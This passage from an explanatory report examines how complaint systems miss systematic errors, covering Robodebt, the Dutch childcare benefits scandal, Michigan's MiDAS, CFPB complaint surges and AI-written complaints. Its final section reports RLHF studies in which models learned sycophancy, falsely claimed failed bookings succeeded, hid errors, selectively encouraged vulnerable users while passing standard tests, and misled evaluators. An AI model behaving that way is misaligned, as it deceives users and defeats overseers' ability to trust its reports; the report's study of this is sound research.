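Claimants had started a class action on the day the minister announced the change. The 2020 settlement added $112 million in compensation, including legal costs, to the refunds. Split equally among the 381,000 people who received refunds, that would be less than $300 each. After the Royal Commission revealed how much officials knew, claimants sought to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, subject to court approval.

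### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority pays working parents an advance for childcare costs and settles the amount later. For years, parents who could not document a small part of their costs, or had not paid all of their own share, had to repay the entire advance. In a parliamentary debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, an MP gave the example of a €100 mistake leading to a demand for €10,000. Under a proportional rule, a parent who had €12,000 of costs, received €10,000 and could document €11,900 would repay about €83.

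The tax authority also treated groups of parents as suspects. In 2014 a team set up to catch fraud by intermediaries investigated a childminding agency called Dadim, and in September the authority stopped its clients' benefits. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("fair play, not a power play"; Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), a report for the National Ombudsman, describes how this affected 232 families and calls the treatment disproportionately harsh. The Dutch finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) later conceded that the authority should have established whether the parents were entitled to the money before it stopped paying.

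Families fell into debt and parents gave up their jobs, according to a follow-up letter from the Ombudsman published on berthub.eu. Stopping the payments could also give the authority grounds to reclaim earlier ones. One family had to repay its 2014 benefit because it had not paid all its childcare costs. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, found that the family could not pay for September to December because the authority had stopped its benefit, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. Parents whom the authority labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence also lost the right to an affordable repayment plan.

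A risk model helped decide whom to check by scoring applications. From March 2016 to October 2018, one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who handled the high-scoring files did not learn why the model had selected those files. Parents had even less chance of finding out. They could see that the repayment rule was harsh, but they could not have described the model's use of nationality in a complaint about a reclaimed benefit.

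### Where the Dutch warnings went

Parents objected and appealed from 2014, but the courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so most of their appeals would have looked like correct decisions in any statistics. Warnings also came from inside the authority:

- **2015.** An internal evaluation of the Dadim case concluded that the authority should not continue with this way of working, an MP told the Tweede Kamer. The families did not get their money back.
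- **March 2017.** Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted culpably in the Dadim case and should compensate the parents. Managers set the memo aside, and it became public only in October 2020.
- **August 2017.** The National Ombudsman published his report and recommended apologies and compensation.

The government was slow to respond to the Ombudsman. In September 2017 an official note, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang* (2017), advised the responsible state secretary on the legal consequences of apologising. That month the government told MPs that the approach had suited the political climate of 2013 and 2014, with its pressure to act against abuse, and that individual parents had been inconvenienced (Tweede Kamer (2017)). The official reply to the Ombudsman followed in November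 (Ministerie van Financiën's *Uw rapport "Geen powerplay maar fair play"* (2017)).

In April 2018, more than three and a half years after the payments were stopped in 2014, the Ombudsman was still asking what had happened about the apologies and how many parents had since lodged objections and appeals. The ministry answered in May in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2018). MPs were also asking about progress with the files (Tweede Kamer, 2018). The affected group was small enough that one official could have counted the objections in a few days.

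MPs and journalists kept pursuing the case, and in October 2019 the Council of State changed its interpretation of the law and required repayments to be proportionate. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. A full parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), in February 2024.

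The Dutch state offered each recognised victim at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents, over 170 times the number of families in the 2017 report, and many were still waiting for a decision on their further losses. Palmen, whose memo had not been acted on, became the state secretary in charge of the redress in late 2024.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' and employers' reports for signs of fraud. It could also spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over the weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt. When it found a discrepancy, it sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many people had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked the account. If no reply came, the software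 could issue a finding of fraud without an official examining the case.

The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, plus interest. Someone the system flagged as overpaid by $1,000 owed $5,000 before interest, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Lawmakers had just taken $10 million from the fund to balance the budget.

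Claimants who tried to complain often could not reach anyone. Michigan's auditor general reported in 2016 that about nine in ten calls to the agency's helpline had gone unanswered. The number of complaints recorded in those years would therefore have depended mainly on how many people the helpline could handle. Michigan Public reported that Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed the state to re-examine every fraud finding without waiting for claimants to ask.

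Fully automated fraud findings ended in August 2015, a few months after a trade union and several claimants sued in federal court. The state then reviewed its past decisions. Of about 22,000 cases in the first review, it found 93 per cent wrong. A 2018 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, gives the final totals:

| Type of fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | about 85% |
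| Some human involvement | 22,589 | about 44% |

About 44,000 of the nearly 63,000 cases in the MiDAS review were reversed. The review covered people whether or not they had appealed, so its figures avoid the self-selection in appeal records. Cases with human involvement were reversed much less often than those without it, though the two groups may have differed in difficulty. In both groups, a claimant who said the finding was wrong was right about half the time or more.

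A reversal did not always lead to a refund, often because the agency had not yet collected any of the penalty. In May 2017 the agency reported that it owed money in only 13 per cent of the reversed cases and had paid out $722,093 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)). Three months later it reported total refunds of more than $20.8 million (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017)).

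Compensation took longer. In a separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants had to establish that they could sue the state for damages. The Michigan Supreme Court agreed in July 2022, and the state settled for $20 million that October. At the end of 2023 the agency was still planning to replace its old technology. Its statement on another critical audit, of the pandemic years, highlighted charges against 162 "fraudsters" (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023)).

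### Where the signal was lost

In these cases, error detection failed mainly after people had recognised the errors and tried to report them.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a signal? | Staff warnings, complaints and tribunal rulings | Objections, appeals and an internal memo | Calls, appeals and lawsuits |
| Did anyone count it? | In part; many disputes went unrecorded as complaints | The Ombudsman was still asking for figures in 2018 | Most calls went unanswered |
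| Did anyone read it? | Yes, mainly for faults in the letters and website | Yes, in 2015 and 2017 | Little sign of it before the lawsuits |
| Did those in charge believe it? | They publicly denied it | They defended the approach as a product of its time | The agency presumed fraud |
| What led to a change? | Federal Court cases, 2019 | Press, MPs and a court ruling, 2019 | A federal lawsuit, 2015 |

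Complaints still contributed to the outcome. People who disputed their own debts brought the Australian court cases, and the 2017 Dutch report gave MPs and journalists a documented group of victims. But in each country the agency changed course only when a complaint reached, or was about to reach, a body that could force it to.

### Why the institutions dismissed complaints

Complaints do little to weaken a presumption of fraud, because guilty people would deny the accusation too. Suppose an official believes that 95 of every 100 accused people are guilty, and expects 90 per cent of the innocent and 60 per cent of the guilty to protest. A protest then lowers the estimated chance of guilt only from 95 to 93 per cent. Even thousands of protests need not change the official's mind, because the official expects most accused people to protest. Only a check that does not rely on the accused person's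 word, such as a review of a random sample, can show that the starting figure is wrong. When Michigan finally ran such a check, it reversed most of the findings.

Two of the systems also treated a lack of response as evidence. In Robodebt's 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of people did not respond, and the department went on to apply averaging to people who did not answer. In MiDAS, an unread questionnaire could lead to a finding of fraud. When few people report errors, an institution normally learns too little about them, but in these systems silence also caused more errors, and each one looked like a case that nobody had contested.

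Settling complaints one by one also hid the pattern of errors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people who found old payslips and kept calling could get their debts reduced and end their disputes, while those who stayed in debt had the least evidence. The Royal Commission concluded in its chapter on automation that this was a systemic failure on which individual rights of review "could make no impression".

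The agencies had financial or political reasons not to believe the complaints. The Australian government had counted the savings in its budget before the system worked, and the commission describes officials under intense pressure to deliver them. In Michigan the penalties were a source of income. In the Netherlands the pressure was mainly political, after public anger over benefit fraud. An agency that relies on savings or penalties loses money by accepting a complaint, and far more by accepting that the same error affects everyone.

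Legal advice could have overcome these obstacles, but officials in Australia and the Netherlands withheld it from the people who needed it. The Australian advice of 2014 and the Dutch memo of 2017 both made the same points as the complainants, with more authority. Withholding the Australian advice did particular damage because the Ombudsman was the only person who had both the complaints and a duty to examine the law. Of the four reasons, this one is the most specific to these scandals, since for most faulty systems there is no legal warning to withhold. The other three could occur in any large institution without anybody lying.

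The Royal Commission's 57 recommendations address some of these failures. They include a legal duty for public servants to help the Ombudsman, publication of first-level tribunal decisions on social security that raise important points of law, a system for alerting senior officials to significant rulings, and a body to audit automated decisions. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues* describes a bill to create the duty to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says that the government has since implemented the recommendations on budgeting and on agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman.

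### Simple faults and a biased sample

The methods in these scandals were fairly easy to understand. Anyone who worked for only half the year can see that dividing their pay by 26 fortnights gives the wrong answer, as Ms D and Mr S did. A parent can see that a €100 mistake should not cost €10,000. These cases show more about how institutions handle complaints than about whether people can spot errors, and the institutions failed even when the complaints were correct and precise. If a loan is refused using a model that neither the applicant nor the lender's staff can explain, and the applicant can complain only that they should have got the loan, a reluctant institution can dismiss the complaint much more easily.

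The Dutch risk model is the exception, and it is closer to current AI systems. Parents could not see that their nationality had counted against them, and they were focused on the all-or-nothing rule. The Data Protection Authority examined the tax authority's systems, much as the Finnish ombudsman had examined the credit score, and established that the systems used nationality.

Inquiries also study only disasters, not cases where a benefits office noticed a cluster of complaints and promptly corrected the faulty rule. These three cases therefore show how complaints can fail, but not how often they do. Hindsight can also make warnings seem more obvious than they were. The Australian government produced more than 958,000 documents for the Robodebt royal commission, and a warning that stands out in a finished report may have been one email among thousands at the time. To estimate how often institutions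 dismiss sound complaints, researchers would need to sample automated systems regardless of whether they ended in scandal, and compare each system's complaint files with an independent check of its decisions. Michigan came closest to such a check when it reviewed all its fraud findings, but most calls to its helpline had gone unanswered, so the record of complaints was largely missing.

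## Complaint statistics since 2022: mistaken, strategic and AI-written complaints

Officials in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan dismissed complaints that were largely justified. But some complaints are unfounded, and anyone can now use a chatbot to write a long, legal-sounding complaint in a minute. If unfounded complaints multiply, officials will have a better excuse for ignoring justified ones, and the statistics will be harder to interpret.

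### Honest, strategic and mass-produced complaints

Many people who complain without good cause are mistaken, like the couples who expected equal limits on their Apple Cards. In 2025, according to the CFPB, many people disputing a debt asked the collector for the original "wet ink" contract, apparently believing that the debt was void without one. Others objected to credit bureaus compiling data about them at all, which US law allows.

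Other people complain for gain. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau must usually delete an entry that it can't verify within about 30 days. Someone who disputes an accurate record of a late payment may therefore get it removed if the lender doesn't reply, and credit repair firms charge customers to file such disputes. People can misuse copyright notices in a similar way. In November 2023 Google sued two people, alleging that they had opened at least 65 accounts and sent thousands of false notices to push competitors out of its search results. The notices covered more than 117,000 web addresses.

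Groups also coordinate complaints. Meta reported in December 2021 that it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members filed hundreds, sometimes thousands, of false reports against activists and other government critics, trying to get them removed from the platform. Such mass reporting can cause wrongful decisions, which the targets then have to appeal.

Software can send large numbers of mistaken complaints without anyone intending harm. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a random sample from more than 108 million copyright takedown requests to Google's search engine, most of them sent by automated systems. About 4 per cent of the sampled requests targeted material that clearly did not match the copyrighted work, and over a quarter were of doubtful validity for other reasons.

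But mass-produced complaints can also be right. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service received about 306,000 complaints in 2024–25, up from about 199,000 the year before. Much of the rise concerned commissions that lenders had paid to car dealers without properly telling borrowers. Claims firms filed many of these complaints in bulk for profit, but the error was real and systematic, and in October 2025 the UK's financial regulator proposed compensation on about 14 million car finance agreements.

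### From 352,400 complaints to 6.6 million

The CFPB's complaint system shows how hard it is to tell these kinds apart in bulk.

| Year | Complaints received | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 29% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 92% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 108% |

Complaints had already nearly tripled by the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The Bureau received more than 500,000 complaints about credit and consumer reporting in the first nine months of 2021, against 319,000 in all of 2020, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB Report Highlights Consumer Issues with Leading Credit Reporting Agencies* (2022). Growth was slowest in the two years that included ChatGPT's release and fastest after that. AI tools may well have contributed to the later doublings, but they can't have started the growth.

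Complaints about credit and consumer reporting made up 88 per cent of the 2025 total. They rose from about 70,000 in the month of January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). Since 2019 they have increased about 38-fold, while all other complaints have roughly quadrupled. The number of people complaining is smaller than these figures suggest, because one form can produce complaints about up to four companies.

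The growth is also uneven across the country. According to the Bureau's figures, Georgians filed about 29 times as many credit reporting complaints per person as Vermonters in 2025, but only 2.6 times as many mortgage complaints. Credit reports may contain more errors in Georgia, but are very unlikely to contain 29 times as many. Credit repair firms and online advice probably explain some of the gap, because they reach some places more than others.

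Errors in credit reports can't have multiplied by 38 in six years, so the rise in complaints mostly reflects how many people complain and how often. Most of the complaints could still be valid. If a fifth of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files could get a report changed, as in the Federal Trade Commission's 2012 study, about 40 million people would have grounds to complain, far more than the Bureau hears from.

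### Who decides that a complaint is false

The CFPB does not rule on complaints, so the company the person complained about decides. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints, 8 per cent of those the CFPB forwarded, because they suspected the consumer of fraud, either in the complaint or with a financial product. One nationwide credit bureau, which the CFPB does not name, made more than 90 per cent of these returns.

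People often send the same complaint to all three nationwide bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. If each received about a third of the complaints against them, one bureau suspected fraud in roughly a quarter of its complaints and the other two in 1 or 2 per cent at most. Complainants are very unlikely to be that much more dishonest towards one company than towards its competitors. The one-quarter figure mainly reflects how that bureau classifies complaints, so it would be a very misleading estimate of the false-complaint rate.

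The bureaus also disagree about a simpler fact, whether complainants had already disputed the error with them. About 90 per cent of complainants say they had. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed this in about 37 per cent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 per cent, whereas Experian found earlier disputes slightly more often than consumers reported them (CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025)). The CFPB has since made an earlier dispute a condition for complaining about a credit report.

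The share of complaints that a bureau resolves in the consumer's favour is not a reliable guide to how many are valid, because it can also reflect how closely the bureau is supervised. ProPublica (2026) calculated that this share fell at Experian from nearly 20 per cent in 2024 to less than 1 per cent in 2025, and that TransUnion was granting relief about half as often by October 2025 as before that summer. The bureaus blame a surge in illegitimate complaints, but Equifax faced the same surge and showed no similar decline. Equifax was the only one of the three bound by a recent settlement with the CFPB over how it handled disputes. From early 2025 the CFPB's new leadership froze investigations and dropped enforcement actions, including some against TransUnion. Weaker supervision explains the difference between the companies better than a sudden rise in dishonesty does, although TransUnion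 also says that it changed how it handles complaints from third parties.

The case of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, shows how a wrong classification can harm someone with a valid complaint. Her former husband's $240,000 student loan appeared on her credit report and lowered her score by about 85 points. She disputed it twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. She then sent TransUnion a dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she did not owe the money. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her. In January 2026 she sued all three bureaus.

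The CFPB and a House subcommittee had earlier found that the bureaus used overly broad methods to spot third parties and dismissed legitimate complaints as a result. The bureaus have few people to look more closely at complaints. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers for disputes covering 38 million entries. If they had checked every entry themselves, they would have had about half a minute for each. TransUnion says it has since added staff.

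### The 2026 reforms

The CFPB attributes the growth to credit repair organisations, social media influencers who urge their followers to complain, AI tools that act for consumers, and businesses that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores. In June 2026 CFPB officials declared that they could not rely on complaint data as a reflection of "actual market conditions". By then they had already begun to make complaining harder:

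- **February.** New notices warn people to dispute credit report errors with the bureau first. People must also attest that their complaint is truthful and that they have made such a dispute, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a non-profit that represents low-income consumers, points out that the notices appear before complaints on any subject, not just credit reports.
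- **June.** Anyone opening an online account must verify both an email address and a mobile phone number. The Bureau is also considering letting credit bureaus return a complaint if the person has not disputed the error with them first.
- **August.** The Bureau stopped publishing complainants' own accounts of what happened, on the ground that they are one-sided and that it cannot verify them. It has moved the accounts it had already published to an online reading room.

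In *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, the National Consumer Law Center objected that the Bureau had not explained how it would tell abuse from legitimate concerns or offered evidence that abuse was widespread. The centre sees the volume of complaints as a sign of persistent errors in credit reports and expects the new steps to deter honest people. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, also noted that the Bureau had not specified how it would identify abuse.

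The Bureau cites the volume of complaints as evidence of abuse and the centre cites it as evidence of error, but neither has shown what share of the complaints is justified. The credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024, which suggests that the complaints identified many more real errors than before. But the Bureau found that companies defined relief differently, and a credit bureau may delete an accurate entry because checking it costs more than deleting it.

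The centre's point about friction is better supported. Completed reports rose when the Federal Trade Commission simplified its fraud-report site, so extra steps will presumably put some people off. The early signs are mixed. News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026) reported that complaints from New York, New Jersey and Connecticut rose by 29 per cent over the past year, well below the earlier doublings, while the number of people who got relief fell by 17 per cent. Relief per complaint therefore fell by more than a third, but it should have risen if the new hurdles had mainly removed unfounded complaints.

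### Agentic flooding

Other public bodies report similar surges. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term *agentic flooding* for cases where AI agents, including ordinary chatbots, substantially strain a government service by sharply increasing the number or complexity of requests it receives.

The researchers used language models to search for cases in 12 countries and checked the results by hand. Of the 2,288 services that came up, 84 in 11 jurisdictions met three conditions: AI could plausibly have made requests easier to make, demand had changed accordingly, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. Officials made that attribution in 58 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

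The study can't establish whether AI caused any of the surges or how common such surges are. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT, and an official who blames AI may be wrong. The study may also miss many cases, because officials notice AI in long free texts much more easily than in tick-box forms. In 87 per cent of the cases, people used a chatbot to write the text and handled everything else themselves.

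Requests grew more complex in 90 per cent of the cases studied, more numerous in 60 per cent, and both in half. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attributed a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that these claimants were more likely to win.

Data protection regulators have had a similar experience. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45 per cent more than in 2024, and concluded 11,734. Its chairperson said that many of the complaints involved AI-generated submissions, according to Irish Legal News' *Data protection complaints surge by 45 per cent* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the regulator has warned that these submissions may be inaccurate. The regulator now advises people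 to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, received 555 complaints in 2024 and 2,725 in 2025. The supervisor linked the rise to AI tools and rejected most of the complaints as inadmissible, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* (2026). Many were about companies and national authorities, which other regulators oversee. An inadmissible complaint may therefore be justified but sent to the wrong office, perhaps on a chatbot's advice.

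### How many complaints AI writes, and whether they succeed

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimates that by late 2024 AI had helped to write about 18 per cent of the text in complaints to the CFPB. The paper analyses about 687,000 complaint texts that the CFPB used to publish, comparing how often certain words appeared with the rates typical of human and AI writing. This method can estimate the share of AI-assisted text in a large collection, but it can't identify individual texts. The share was slightly higher in areas with less formal education, at 19.9 against 17.4 per cent. That gap is small, but it suggests that chatbots help some of the people who used to find complaining difficult.

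AI-written complaints also seem to succeed more often. *Large Language Models Can Enhance Persuasion Through Linguistic Feature Alignment* (Shin and Kim, 2024) reports that, among more than 820,000 CFPB complaints, companies granted relief more often when an AI detector classified the text as probably AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, and people who use chatbots may differ in other ways, such as persistence. But in the paper's experiments, readers also responded more favourably to complaints that ChatGPT had edited.

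If better writing makes relief more likely, relief is weaker evidence that a complaint was true. But chatbots may narrow the gap in payments that Haendler and Heimer found between better- and less-educated complainants. Since August 2026 the Bureau has not published the texts of new complaints, so researchers can no longer follow these trends in them.

### Two effects on detection

When complaining becomes easier, the reporting rate rises, which helps to detect systematic errors, but so does the false-complaint rate, which hinders detection. The table shows how the two effects combine in the earlier example of a lender that wrongly refuses 4 per cent of group G and 2 per cent of everyone else. It gives the average number of decisions the betting test needs to flag G, if G is the only group tested and the stake is ideal.

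| Reporting rate | False-complaint rate | Complaints per 100,000 decisions | Share that are justified | Decisions needed to flag G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 306 | 36% | 183,000 |
| 20% | 0.2% | 636 | 69% | 24,000 |
| 5% | 2% | 2,066 | 5% | 3,000,000 |
| 20% | 2% | 2,396 | 18% | 98,000 |

In the last row, wronged people complain four times as often as before and everyone else ten times as often. There are nearly eight times as many complaints and a smaller share of them are justified, yet the test detects the error after about half as many decisions.

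Let r be the reporting rate and f the false-complaint rate. Per 100,000 decisions, G files 180 × (r − f) more complaints than its 10 per cent share of the total. Random variation grows only with the square root of the total, which consists mostly of false complaints, so a fourfold rise in r compensates for roughly a sixteenfold rise in f. A regulator therefore can't conclude from a fall in the justified share of complaints that the channel has become worse at finding systematic errors.

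A surge in complaints helps statistical analysis but makes it harder to correct individual decisions. Suppose the lender's staff can examine 300 complaints per 100,000 decisions. In the first row, they can examine almost all the complaints and find nearly all of the 110 justified ones. In the last row, 440 complaints are justified, but 300 picked at random contain only about 55 of them.

The calculation also assumes that false complaints are equally common in every group. Suppose instead that the lender wrongs 2 per cent of both groups, that 20 per cent of wronged people complain, and that credit repair firms advertise mainly to G. If 3 per cent of G's correctly treated members complain and 2 per cent of the others do, G files 13.6 per cent of the complaints. That is a stronger signal than the real error produced in the first row, even though the lender wrongs both groups at the same rate.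 More complaints would only make the false alarm come sooner. Because the CFPB's data have large regional differences, this is a more serious problem for them than the volume of complaints.

### What the remedies do

Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had responded in just over half of their 84 cases, in 14 of them by adding friction. Japanese officials blocked submissions to a public consultation by internet address, and Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Friction is quick to introduce, but it most deters poorer and less digitally skilled people, who are often already missing from complaint channels.

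A *fee* lowers both the false-complaint rate and the reporting rate, and for small losses it may stop nearly everyone from complaining. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service charges only some complainants. Since April 2025, claims firms and other professional representatives have paid £250 for each case after their first ten each year, with £175 taken off if the complaint succeeds. People who complain for themselves pay nothing. The discount encourages firms to choose sound cases, but if nobody outside the lender can judge its decisions, firms will drop good and bad cases alike.

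*Identity checks* stop people from inventing complainants or filing in other people's names, and let an institution limit how many complaints each person makes. They don't stop a real person who is mistaken, disputes an accurate entry or sends 4,000 pages, and they would not have stopped the Vietnamese network entirely, because some of its members used their real accounts. The checks also lower the reporting rate, because people without their own mobile phone now need help to use the CFPB's online system.

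The CFPB requires people to dispute with the credit bureau before they complain to the agency, which saves it a lot of work. But the rule also moves complaints into the companies' internal systems, and there is no public data on how often those systems help people. Outside analysts looking for systematic errors lose access even to justified complaints.

*Grouping duplicates* does not discourage anyone from complaining. If the CFPB counted each person once per disputed entry, a firm would gain no extra weight by filing the same dispute ten times, and staff could answer all ten together. Companies marked about 302,200 complaints as duplicates in 2025, but a single credit bureau marked more than 60 per cent of them, so the regulator would do better to apply its own definition. Grouping complaints by wording is becoming less useful, since a chatbot can phrase the same complaint in many ways.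 It can also mislead, because thousands of borrowers who use the same template may all be victims of the same hidden commission. Grouping by account or by the rule in dispute avoids both problems.

*Random sampling* is the only one of these remedies that measures the false-complaint rate. Independent reviewers would check the files for a few hundred complaints to establish which were justified. With separate samples for each group, they could also check whether a group complains more because it suffers more errors. Sampling does not change the reporting rate and adds little work. The CFPB could start with the 469,800 complaints that companies returned as suspected fraud. Reviewing a random 400 of them would give the share that came from honest people to within about 5 percentage points.

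## Training experiments: AI systems optimized for approval and few complaints

An organisation can estimate how many of its decisions were wrong by checking a random sample of files. Counting complaints is easier, and the organisation may reward its staff or its software for keeping the count low. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes unreliable once people or systems gain from changing it. Complaints fall when a system makes fewer errors, but also when it hides its errors, when it leads people to blame something else, or when complaining becomes so tiresome that people give up.

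The lender in the worked example wrongly refuses 2,200 of every 100,000 applicants. Five per cent of those 2,200 complain, as do 0.2 per cent of all other applicants. The table compares two ways of reducing the number of complaints.

| | Wrongly refused | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2,200 | 306 |
| The lender halves its errors | 1,100 | 253 |
| The lender halves the reporting rate | 2,200 | 251 |

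A manager who looked only at complaints would slightly prefer the lender that had corrected nothing.

### From ratings to a reward

Most chatbots learn partly from people's ratings, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In outline it works like this:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes several answers to the same question, and people mark the one they prefer. Users may also click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
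3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle repeats many times.

The ratings record whether an answer looked right to the person who rated it, so a wrong answer that looks right earns the same rating as a correct one. A reward for few complaints has the same problem, because people don't complain about errors they don't know about.

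Step 4 can also magnify small biases among the raters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In the standard reward model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

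If raters choose an agreeable answer over a correcting one 60 per cent of the time, the agreeable answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × r), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Each unit of β therefore multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by 1.5. A chatbot that originally agreed 20 per cent of the time does so 27 per cent of the time at β = 1, 65 per cent at β = 5 and 94 per cent at β = 10. If it had never agreed with false beliefs, training would not make it start. In the paper's experiments such differences in reward were common, and they changed the model's behaviour in every configuration.

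### Simulated users and a booking that failed

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on ratings from users instead of paid evaluators. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on the ratings and ran the conversations again.

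In one setting, the user wanted to book something such as a flight, and the model's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often told users that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. It also asked for more information as if it had not yet tried to book. These responses avoided the bad rating but left the user without a booking.

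In another setting, users talked about personal problems such as the temptation to take drugs. The researchers made only 2 per cent of the users easily led, and these users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from what they revealed in conversation and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Reading real conversations is a better check, but someone who reads 50 at random still has a more than one in three chance of seeing none from the 2 per cent.

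Two countermeasures had limited success. Mixing in safety training data did little in the conversations about personal problems, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the total. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

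The users were simulated, and the researchers concede that some of their ratings were unrealistic. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many real users would reward such behaviour. It does show that a small minority can be enough for a system to learn it, and that average scores may not reveal what happens to those users.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

The booking model could lie because users saw its messages but not its tool. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this situation mathematically. Its main example is an assistant that installs software and can show or hide an error message.

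Suppose the installation has failed. A failure that the user knows about has a value of −5, and a hidden one has a value of −6 because the user will go on to rely on the software. Leaving the computer untouched would have had a value of 0. A rater who sees no error message assigns probability *p* to the assistant having hidden a failure and 1 − *p* to it having changed nothing.

| Action | What the rater sees | True value | Value to the rater |
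|---|---|---|---|
| Show the error | An error message | −5 | −5 |
| Hide the error | Nothing | −6 | −6 × *p* |

At *p* = 0.5, the rater scores hiding the error at −3, higher than showing it, even though hiding is actually worse. The ratings favour honesty only if the rater suspects a hidden failure behind at least five in six silences (*p* ≥ 5/6).

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Suspicious raters can cause the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the assistant wastes effort proving that it did its job. In their example, it prints a long log that the user would rather not see. They prove that if raters see only part of what happens, and training produces behaviour that looks best to them but is not truly best, that behaviour must involve at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

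If developers knew *p*, they could correct for it. In four small test cases, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information to distinguish the right behaviour from the wrong one. Outside a test case, nobody knows *p* precisely. Like these raters, a refused applicant has only partial information. Applicants see the letter but not the file, and most have little idea how often there is a mistake behind such a letter.

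### When the rater cannot check in time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the problem with people. One model answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers compared these judgements with known correct results, before and after training the models for approval. For the questions, they used two reward models, one built on judgements of similar answers and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users.

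| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong results approved before training | Wrong results approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
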